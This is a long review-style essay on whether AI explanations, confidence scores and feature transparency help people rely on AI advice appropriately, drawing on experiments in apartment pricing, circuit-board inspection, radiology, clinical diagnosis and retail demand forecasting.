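A confidence score is a more direct way than an explanation to get people to trust an AI in some cases and doubt it in others. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in a task where people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After guessing, participants could keep their answer or take the AI's. The researchers chose cases spread evenly over the AI's range of confidence, so it was often unsure. In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants also saw the AI's chance of being correct, given as a number of times out of 10.

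People who didn't see the AI's confidence score accepted its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the score relied on the AI significantly more when its confidence was above 80%. In a second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP chart instead of the score. In principle, the chart could have shown them when the AI was uncertain, because the bars for and against an answer nearly cancel out in those cases. But they relied on the AI equally at all levels of confidence, much like people who saw only its answer. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, although confidence scores had a clear effect in a group of the same size.

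The confidence scores made people's trust in the AI more appropriate but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Participants got 65% of the cases right on their own, against 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. Knowing that the AI might be wrong didn't help them much, because their own answers were no more likely to be right. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to help more when people have information the model lacks.

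In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, how much the AI's probabilities helped people depended on the task. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read its explanations, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. On the law questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

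An explanation can also express confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure" and others with "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more often than with the models' usual explanations. However, Steyvers and colleagues got this result by selecting responses in which the wording happened to match, and did not run a new experiment with matched explanations.

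## Do explanations help people catch a wrong prediction?

Explanations helped factory workers catch an AI's mistakes in one experiment, but in another they made people estimating apartment prices worse at catching mistakes. Both experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses before collecting data. The best available account of the difference is that only the factory workers had something to check the explanations against.

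### Too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated what New York apartments had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. Everyone who had a model also saw the same predicted price for nearly every apartment, but the model's presentation varied. Some people saw a black box that gave only the prediction. Others saw the whole calculation, a linear regression that used either two inputs or all eight. The two-input version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Showing the model's own calculation is about as faithful as an explanation can be, so the results can't be due to an unfaithful explanation.

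The model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size, a weakness anyone could find in its coefficients. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to its predicted price. An invented apartment has no true price, but the prediction was surely much too high, and a participant who noticed the problem would have estimated a much lower price.

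In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input calculation understood the model best. Their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 for people who saw the same model as a black box. This understanding didn't improve their estimates. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although people would have done better on average by simply copying its predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the calculation stayed closer to the model's mistake:

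| How people saw the model | Average estimate, New York prices | Average estimate, typical US prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, calculation shown | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Two inputs, black box | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Eight inputs, calculation shown | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Eight inputs, black box | $1.25 million | $122,000 |

The right-hand column shows the same pattern in the second experiment, where the researchers divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. In both experiments, people who saw the calculation were also less accurate about a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model did better on that apartment than people with a model.

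### Was it overload?

In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before learning that there was a model. They then saw the model and could revise their estimates. This time, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no sign that showing the calculation made people worse at correcting the mistake (p = 0.85 for the apartment with three bathrooms).

One possible reason for the change is information overload. A screen full of coefficients may draw attention away from the apartment, while people who had already priced it had looked at it properly. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who could see the calculation guessed high because they could work out that the model would predict a high price. People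 with the black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for such a strange layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed people's own first estimate instead.

The fourth experiment used only the two-input model and eliminated this source of anchoring by removing the guessing step. Half of the participants also saw a message in red above the odd apartments, which pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

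| Average estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms | Calculation shown | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

The gap remained without a warning, so anchoring on the guesses can't be the whole explanation, but the gap disappeared when there was a warning. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning cut the gap from $110,000 to $50,000, and the smaller gap was no longer statistically significant.

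Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that overload was the likely cause. They have strong evidence that people who saw the calculation tended to overlook the odd layout, but weaker evidence about why. A warning would help anyone who had overlooked the layout, whatever the reason, so it can't show that overload was the cause. If too much detail were the problem, people should also do worse with eight coefficients than with two. People who saw all eight were the worst at predicting the model and made slightly larger errors on ordinary apartments. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, showing the calculation raised estimates by about $120,000 with two inputs and $130,000 with eight. At the lower prices, it raised them by $14,000 in both cases.

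Perhaps even two coefficients are enough to distract people. The calculation may also have reassured them. Someone who sees a price add up from bathrooms and floor area may feel that they have checked the price, when they have only checked the addition. The researchers didn't record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so these experiments can't show which explanation is right. In either case, the calculation did harm by drawing people's attention away from the apartment.

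### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The Siemens experiment by Senoner and colleagues had the opposite result. Its 48 factory workers had almost 14 years of experience on average, and each judged 200 images of circuit boards with the help of an AI quality score. Workers who also saw heatmaps of possible defects reached a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for workers who saw only the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers with heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

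The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those who saw only a score overruled 57.7%. Accuracy improved because radiologists with heatmaps followed correct advice more often, 82.1% of the time compared with 72.4% for those without.

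These percentages hide how few mistakes there were to catch. The accuracy figures for the AI imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. It was also wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, with the same split. Here are the results converted into the average number of mistakes per person:

| | Mistakes where the AI was right | Mistakes where the AI was wrong |
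|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 12.7 of 195 | 0.7 of 5 |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 2.7 of 195 | 0.2 of 5 |
| Radiologists, score only | 12.4 of 45 | 2.1 of 5 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 8.1 of 45 | 2.5 of 5 |

Even in the factory, nearly all of the benefit came from following correct advice. Heatmaps prevented about ten mistakes per worker this way, and only half a mistake per worker by helping them catch a wrong prediction. The improvement in catching wrong predictions is statistically significant, but it was measured on the same five boards for every worker, and another five might have given a different result. The radiologists' decline was also measured on five images and could be due to chance.

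Persuasion alone still can't explain the workers' results. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 195 boards right and missed all five of its mistakes. Workers with heatmaps averaged about 197, and 73% of them did better than the AI. They followed good advice more often and bad advice less often, a combination that few experiments have found.

The radiologists were too cautious. Both groups found about six of the seven lesions, one more than the AI did. But the group without heatmaps also saw lesions in about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays, and the group with heatmaps did in about ten. The heatmaps' only benefit was therefore about four fewer false alarms per radiologist. This is useful because a false alarm can send a healthy patient for another scan, but it doesn't make radiologists better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

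### What can the user check?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets people verify the answer, which is one way to make sense of these results. In their maze example, finding a route is slow but checking a highlighted one is quick. They compare this to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

On this view, the type of explanation matters less than whether people can use it to check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two uses of highlighted text. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace. A reader can confirm the answer at a glance. In the other example, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, and the reader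 can't rule that out without reading the rest. If the label is wrong, the highlighted praise makes the mistake harder to suspect because it seems to support the label.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, people with the AI outperformed both in only three, and in those three they also did so when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. A split this clean is suspicious because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results. Experiments outside their list are therefore a better test.

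Fok and Weld list the apartment experiments as an example of an explanation that doesn't allow verification. This seems right in practice, since the coefficients let people check the model's arithmetic but not whether a third bathroom in a tiny apartment is worth $350,000. The explanation may not have been useless in principle, because the researchers who ran the experiments used the coefficients to find the model's weakness. But they were looking for it, while the participants had a price to estimate and little reason to search for faults. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and a check that takes that much initiative will rarely happen. Their argument explains why showing people the calculation didn't help them, but not why it did harm.

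The factory experiment is not on the list, but it seems to fit the argument, even though two of the 24 tasks without verification also involved heatmaps of images. The factory's heatmaps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, and every worker had a picture of a faultless board. If the heatmap marked a corner, the worker could compare that corner in both pictures and see whether a component was missing, much as someone can check a highlighted route through a maze by following it.

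Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with people from Mechanical Turk, who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. This small difference suggests that using the heatmaps didn't require years of experience. It fits the idea that people mainly needed to know where to look and what they should see there.

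One objection is that these heatmaps didn't explain anything. They showed workers where a defect might be, which the score didn't, and an unexplained cross on the picture might have helped just as much. Fok and Weld could accept this, because they care about whether people can check an answer, not whether they understand the AI. For a company, though, the experiment is better evidence for showing people where to look than for showing them how a model works.

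### Why the radiologists gained anyway

The heatmaps in the medical experiment marked the regions that mattered most to the AI's prediction, but they didn't show whether a faint shadow in one of those regions was a lesion. Radiologists still have to judge that themselves, which is the hard part of the job, and they have no picture of the same patient's lungs without the lesion to compare against.

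When the AI misses a lesion, its heatmap may not mark the right spot, so the radiologist still has to search the whole image. Fok and Weld describe a similar limit in the maze example. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but if the route runs into a wall, there may still be another way out. Heatmaps didn't help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, as we would expect from Fok and Weld's argument.

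The radiologists' overall improvement fits Fok and Weld's argument less well. Fok and Weld expect an explanation that doesn't help people verify the AI's answer to raise accuracy when the AI is better than the person, because the explanation makes people trust the AI. The AI was much better by a simple count, getting 45 of the 50 X-rays right, while radiologists with heatmaps averaged about 39. On balanced accuracy, however, the radiologists with heatmaps scored slightly higher (83.8% against the AI's 82.2%). That measure gives the seven X-rays with lesions as much weight as the 43 without, and radiologists were good at finding lesions. Whether they improved on the AI therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm. The experiment also had no group of radiologists without AI, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than radiologists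 alone.

Heatmaps contributed almost nothing to one of the prominent successes in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. In that experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and reached 87.7% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone. Adding heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### When the explanation is absurd

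An explanation might still help people notice a wrong answer even if it can't confirm a right one. Fok and Weld's example is an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan while highlighting something outside the lung. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a very similar situation in a 2023 trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI gave its own ratings, and about half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

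The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted features of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows, with the last figure from MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*:

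| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased models, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour told MDedge that the team had made the faults obvious and expected participants to notice them. The losses came mainly from diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have.

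Fok and Weld's argument partly explains this. A heatmap that highlights the collarbone shows that the AI has a bad reason for its prediction, but the patient may still have pneumonia. A clinician who notices the problem knows to ignore the AI, but must then make the diagnosis without help. That explains why the heatmaps didn't raise accuracy above 73%, but not why accuracy fell to about 64% with them, since clinicians who ignored the AI should have stayed at about 73%.

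Either the clinicians didn't realise what the heatmaps meant, or they did and the AI's rating influenced them anyway. Jabbour's comment that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating suggests the first, but the trial doesn't show which is right. It was an online survey in which each clinician saw only three cases with a biased model. Someone who saw the same model highlight bones every day might eventually become suspicious, though finding faults in a whole model is usually its developers' job.

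### Does an explanation discourage checking?

Explanations can also change how much people feel they need to check. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's, and about half of the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce mistakes that people had a fair chance of noticing.

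Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with people giving up fewer right answers for the AI's wrong ones. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and these beliefs led them to give up more right answers. The study found no comparable effects on how often people accepted correct advice.

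Only the explanations were assigned at random. People answered survey questions about transparency, trust and responsibility after the 12 tasks, so going along with the AI could have influenced their answers, rather than the reverse. For example, someone who had followed the AI might then describe it as competent. The idea about responsibility is still worth taking seriously because it would apply to most workplaces, where a planner who feels that the system is responsible for the forecast has less reason to check it.

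The SHAP explanation in this experiment could show people that a car's age had lowered its estimated value, but they could check the estimate only if they already knew roughly what the car was worth. Fok and Weld would expect such an explanation to be of little use. If Matschak and colleagues are right, it can even do harm, because people feel they have seen the reasons and so don't check the estimate.

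### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give reasons that are easier to check than a heatmap. If it writes that a scan shows a mass in the left kidney, a radiologist can look at the left kidney. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

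Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those who worked alone, by 12.2 percentage points, and more often than those who saw a bare diagnosis, by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Their own figures on those errors don't support this:

| What radiologists saw | Gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis when its explanation was also wrong |
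|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning made no difference to how often radiologists repeated the model's mistakes. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct, but it disappeared when the analysis included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

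The 80% for the list of five is surprising because the list named four alternatives to the wrong answer. This figure counts only the diagnosis at the top of the list. Perhaps a list with reasons gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made between four and seven mistakes depending on the format, and not always on the same cases. It is also an old model. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones easier for radiologists to spot.

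### Wrong inputs and wrong weights

No explanation can completely verify a sales forecast, because the sales haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will repay a loan. Two applicants with identical files may get the same correct risk assessment, and one may default while the other repays.

A SHAP chart can help a planner catch a wrong input, such as a cancelled promotion that still raises the forecast, but it gives almost no help in catching a wrong weight, such as when the model adds too many units for a holiday.

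The model in the apartment experiments had the second kind of fault. The apartment's details were correct, but the model gave too much weight to the number of bathrooms. A chart like the planner's would have been more useful if someone had entered three bathrooms by mistake, provided people looked at that number.

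## Do explanations help people add what the model does not know?

Explanations can help people add their own knowledge to a forecast, mostly by showing them what the forecast already includes. Explanations of how the model processes that information have had more mixed results. At one fashion company, staff did worse with a model they could understand than with one they couldn't.

Take the store's forecast of 130 units again, and a planner who would have guessed 150 without it. Suppose the town is holding a festival next week that will sell an extra 40 units, and the model has no information about festivals. If the model is right about everything else, the best forecast is 170. In a week without a festival, the best forecast is 130. A planner who splits the difference between 130 and 150 gets 140 both times:

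| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 130 | 130 |
| Planner's own guess | 150 | 150 |
| Average of the two | 140 | 140 |
| Best forecast | 170 | 130 |

The planner can forecast sales of 150 units for different reasons. In the festival week, they expect to sell 110 to the usual customers and 40 to visitors, whereas in the ordinary week they expect to sell all 150 to the usual customers. They are worse than the model at predicting ordinary sales, but they know about the festival. The best forecast for the festival week adds the planner's 40 festival sales to the model's 130 ordinary sales, giving 170, which no average of 130 and 150 can produce.

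### The habit of averaging

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this habit "naïve advice-weighting". In their account, people combine the two numbers like this:

$$\text{final forecast} = w \times \text{own guess} + (1 - w) \times \text{model's forecast}$$

People give their own forecast the same weight $w$ (one minus the weight of advice) each time, whether or not they have valuable private information. A planner who averages their forecast with the algorithm's has a $w$ of 0.5, but the best forecast would need a $w$ of 2 in the festival week and 0 in the ordinary week. With a constant weight, people therefore follow the algorithm too closely when they know something it doesn't, and not closely enough when they don't.

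Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to use a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%, so an average error of 10 units would become 12 to 16.

Splitting the difference can add more error than the private information removes. Suppose one week in ten has a festival. A planner who splits the difference misses by 30 units in festival weeks and by 10 in other weeks, an average of 12. A planner who copies the model misses by 40 in festival weeks and is exactly right in other weeks, an average of 4. The first planner's average error is three times as large, despite knowing about every festival. In this example, averaging beats copying only if more than half of all weeks have a festival.

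Averaging is more sensible than this example suggests, because the planner's ordinary guess here is always too high. The errors of a real planner and a real model often differ in direction and partly cancel out. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, describes a study of five companies in which Blattberg and Hoch found that combining managers' forecasts with a statistical model's improved accuracy. The managers' forecasts explained about a quarter of the variation that the model couldn't. Averaging captures some of what the planner knows, but it wastes the planner's knowledge of which weeks are unusual.

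*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. That could be a problem for planners, who often have to look for information the model lacks. A planner who sees a confident forecast of 130 may never ring the store and hear about the festival.

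### Telling people what the model uses

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told users which inputs, or features, the algorithm used, an approach they call feature transparency. The algorithm can remain a black box, so users don't learn how much each input matters. The list still helped them judge when and how far to depart from the algorithm, and it cut their prediction error by 25%.

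The list is useful because it shows the planner what the forecast already includes and what it leaves out. If the list contains promotions, holidays and prices but no local events, the planner knows to add units for the festival but not for the holiday. Without the list, they might assume that a sophisticated system has allowed for everything, or that it has allowed for none of the factors they can think of.

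A description of the training data doesn't help in the same way. If no input marks the festival weeks, a model trained on three years of sales from 400 stores can't connect the extra sales to a festival and treats them as noise. A planner who learns how much data the model was trained on might still reasonably conclude that it accounts for festivals, because those years probably included many. Facts about the amount of training data also apply equally to every week's forecast. They may change how much the planner trusts the model in general, and so change the constant weight, but they don't help the planner tell a festival week from an ordinary one.

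Even a full list of inputs can mislead. If the festival is in the same week every year and the model uses last year's sales for that week, the 130 may already include some of the extra 40 units. Forecasters call it double counting when someone corrects a forecast for something it already includes. A planner who suspects this could check whether the forecast is higher for the festival week than for the weeks around it.

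### A few facts out of forty

Most explanations show only the inputs that mattered most, not everything the model uses. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study a related design in which an algorithm picks out a few facts about each case for a person to consider but gives no prediction. This design is attractive partly because people can combine those facts with private information.

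How well highlighting facts works depends on how people interpret the selection. In Guo and Spiess's model, a naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and makes a best guess about the rest. A sophisticated reader knows how the algorithm selects facts, so they also draw conclusions from what is missing. For example, if a summary of a job application leaves out work experience, a naive hiring manager assumes that the applicant has about as much as similar applicants, while a sophisticated one works out what the omission implies.

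Guo and Spiess prove that the best design for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. For example, an algorithm could show a house's floor area if the house is expensive and its year of construction if it is cheap. Readers who knew this rule could tell whether the house was expensive from which fact was shown, but everyone else would get one fact of limited use. The best design for sophisticated readers can also be too hard to compute, whereas the best design for naive readers is feasible to compute if the number of highlighted facts has a fixed limit. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

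Guo and Spiess illustrate this with a simulation based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. When the algorithm chose up to ten facts to suit each home, the simulated reader's loss was less than half what it was when the same facts were shown for every home. Showing the chosen facts also worked better than showing all 43. A true fact can push a reader's estimate the wrong way if the home is unusual, so leaving it out can help, provided the algorithm's estimate is more accurate than the reader's. No people took part in the simulation, and they expect real readers to be a mixture of the two types.

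If a forecasting system highlights the holiday and the price, a planner who reads the highlights in the sophisticated way may wrongly infer that the festival makes little difference this week. The system left the festival out because it has no data on festivals. Guo and Spiess's basic model rules this problem out by assuming that the algorithm sees every relevant fact. In a real store, the planner needs the full list of inputs to tell whether the system found a factor unimportant or had no data on it.

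### Asking only for the difference

Another approach is to change what the planner has to estimate. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, an earlier theoretical paper on systems that use human judgement as an input, proposes that companies ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. In the store example, the planner would answer 40 in the festival week and 0 in the ordinary week. If they gave their own forecast, they would answer 150 both times, and nobody could tell which forecast accounted for the festival.

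The paper proves that the adjustment makes predictions more accurate because people's judgements contain random error. A planner who estimates total sales makes errors about both ordinary trade and the festival. If they estimate only the festival's effect, their errors about ordinary trade don't enter the forecast.

Balakrishnan and colleagues applied a similar idea to people who make the final forecast themselves. In their third experiment, they tried to get users to stop weighing their own prediction against the algorithm's and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information. This cut prediction error by 34%. The 25% for feature transparency comes from a separate experiment, so the two figures are only a rough guide to which method works better. A company would probably want both, because planners can't say what the model is missing unless they know what it uses.

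Neither method estimates the size of the festival's effect, but people may adjust the forecast anyway. In a laboratory study that Feddersen describes, Goodwin and colleagues found that people persistently acted on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time.

### When planners override forecasts at work

Most organisations produce statistical forecasts and then let people adjust them. According to Feddersen's review, case studies often find that these adjustments take many hours of work and improve accuracy only slightly. But some kinds of adjustment are much better than others. At a British healthcare company, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that managers' adjustments improved accuracy overall, although the managers were too optimistic. The managers were good at identifying inaccurate forecasts, and their large adjustments helped more often than their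 small ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, Fildes and Goodwin found that large downward adjustments helped, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made forecasts worse on average.

This is roughly what we would expect if the useful adjustments came from private information. Someone who knows about a supply shortage has a reason to make a large change, whereas someone who just feels the number looks low will probably add a little. The kind of knowledge matters too. Edmundson and colleagues found that people who knew the specific product made significantly more accurate forecasts, but people who knew only the industry did not.

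Planners also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They may want to show a manager that they have reviewed the forecast, or help a department get the stock it wants. At the pharmaceutical company, managers made some changes because colleagues liked smooth-looking forecasts. An explanation of the model won't remove these motives. Goodwin found in 2000 that asking people for a reason, or making them request an adjustment explicitly, reduced harmful adjustments but preserved useful ones.

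### The model nobody could read

The best-known field evidence against transparent models comes from *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), a study of employees who decided how many of each product to send to a fashion company's stores. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

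For half the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, promotions, holidays and other information. Employees could understand how the formula worked but not the model. They accepted the model's recommendations more often and performed better with it. Where the formula and the model performed about equally well, employees who overruled the formula caused more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

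To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They concluded that part of the reason was "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they think they understand complex processes better than they do. When a recommendation looked wrong, employees examined the formula, made up a story about how its inputs had led to the result, and overruled the recommendation based on that story.

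Suppose the formula gives last week's sales a weight of 0.5 and the two weeks before it weights of 0.3 and 0.2. A store sold 160 handbags last week and 100 in each of the earlier weeks, so the formula recommends 80 + 30 + 20 = 130. The employee sees that last week's sales raised the recommendation, assumes that a group of tourists came in, and sends 100. The employee may be right, but last week might also have been the start of a trend, in which case the store will run out. Seeing why the formula recommends 130 can feel like knowing why the store sold 160. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, except that nobody asks the employee to test the explanation. Employees using the machine-learning model had no such calculation to examine.

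The study doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the two systems also differed in other ways. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers think this made them more willing to accept its advice. The formula also left out promotions and holidays. An employee who knew about a coming promotion therefore had information that the model used but the formula didn't, and was right to consider changing the formula's recommendation. The two systems could have made different mistakes even though they performed similarly on average.

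Still, the results suggest that employees who overruled the formula often did so for bad reasons. If they had mostly been adding what they knew about promotions, their changes should have improved performance.

Making information easier to interpret had a different effect at the fashion chain Zara. According to IESE Insight, managers often deviated from a system's price recommendations, particularly when they had too many to check. Zara then gave them feedback on the revenue they had achieved and made it easier to interpret. Managers followed the system more, especially those who had overridden it most. Unlike the employees with the three-week formula, they saw the results of their decisions, and a poor result is harder to explain away than a recommendation.

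### Forecasting software that shows its parts

Feddersen's own experiment is a better test of transparency because everyone worked with the same forecasting model. Feddersen recruited people on Mechanical Turk who worked in management or sales, or were students aiming for such jobs. They acted as product managers and reviewed 14-day sales forecasts, based on real Walmart data, for three food products. Each forecast was the sum of a general sales level, a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and the effects of events. For one product on Memorial Day 2016, the general level was 72 units. The yearly pattern lowered this by 28.4, the weekly pattern lowered it by 16.5 because it was a Monday, and the holiday added 43.1, for a forecast of about 70.

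One group saw only the final forecast, a second also saw its parts, and a third could also change those parts, for example by redrawing the weekly pattern. Everyone could change the final numbers directly.

Showing the parts reduced harmful adjustment and made the adjustments vary less. Letting people edit the parts led to adjustments that varied widely and did the most damage overall. People were most satisfied with the version that explained nothing. Participants' comments suggested that transparency could overwhelm people without proper training.

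An edit to one part can also do more damage than a change to a single day, because a mistaken belief about how the product sells can affect more than one day of the forecast. If someone decides that the model is too pessimistic about Mondays, the edit changes both Mondays in the two-week forecast. If they redraw the general sales level, they can change all 14 days.

The participants had no inside knowledge of the stores, so the experiment could test whether transparency discourages needless changes, but not whether it helps people add private information. They could earn a bonus only by improving on the model's forecast, which gave them a reason to change it even when leaving it alone was sensible. Feddersen chose this scheme to resemble companies that don't track adjustments, where people can point to the ones that worked. Planners might edit forecasts more carefully in a company that also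 tracks bad adjustments.

### Explanations that teach people to step back

An explanation can also make people less sure of themselves, according to two experiments published in *Information Systems Research*. In the first, reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents had to choose, for each of four apartments, whether to estimate the listing price themselves or delegate the estimate to an AI without seeing its answer. Before they started, about half saw SHAP-based charts of how each input affected the AI's predictions across many apartments.

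The agents were wildly overconfident. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price, and agents who saw no explanation expected to get 54% right but managed 11%. Those who saw the charts expected 44% and managed 14%. The charts didn't significantly improve the agents' pricing, but they reduced their overconfidence. Agents with explanations delegated 54% of the apartments, compared with 41% for those without, and were better at choosing which ones to keep. The average error fell sharply as a result:

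| Who made the estimates | Average error |
|---|---|
| Agents and AI, no explanation | €335,000 |
| Agents and AI, with explanation | €184,000 |
| AI alone | €114,000 |
| Whichever was better suited each time | €92,000 |

The agents would have done better still by delegating everything. They had little to add because they and the AI saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Even perfect delegation would have cut the AI's error by only about a fifth, as the last row shows.

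The second experiment had similar results with finance and insurance workers who predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 152 remained. Explanations reduced their overconfidence from about 12 percentage points to 4 and raised accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. The effect on confidence came mainly from people who said the AI's approach differed from their own. This suggests the explanations worked by making people question their methods, although the researchers didn't randomly assign whose approach differed from the AI's.

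Explanations also reduced people's confidence on loans they were good at judging. In a preliminary study, people had judged about 80% of these loans correctly, but participants who saw explanations estimated their own chance of being right at only 66%, compared with 70% for those who didn't. If a planner responded to an explanation in the same way, they might rely on the model for the festival week and end up 40 units short. The experiments could hardly detect this risk, because the experts had no information that the model lacked.

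### Adding a fact or correcting the model

These results look contradictory if we ask whether transparency is good for forecasts. They make more sense if we ask what people learned about the model and what they could do with it:

| Setting | What people learned | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online demand forecasts | Which inputs the algorithm used | Change the forecast | Error fell by 25% |
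| Fashion company | How a simple formula worked | Change the recommendation | Accepted less advice and did worse |
| Forecasting software | The parts of each forecast | Change the forecast | Less harmful adjustment |
| Editable software | The parts of each forecast | Change the forecast and its parts | Most harmful adjustment |
| Estate agents | The typical effect of each input | Keep or delegate each case | Error fell by 45% |

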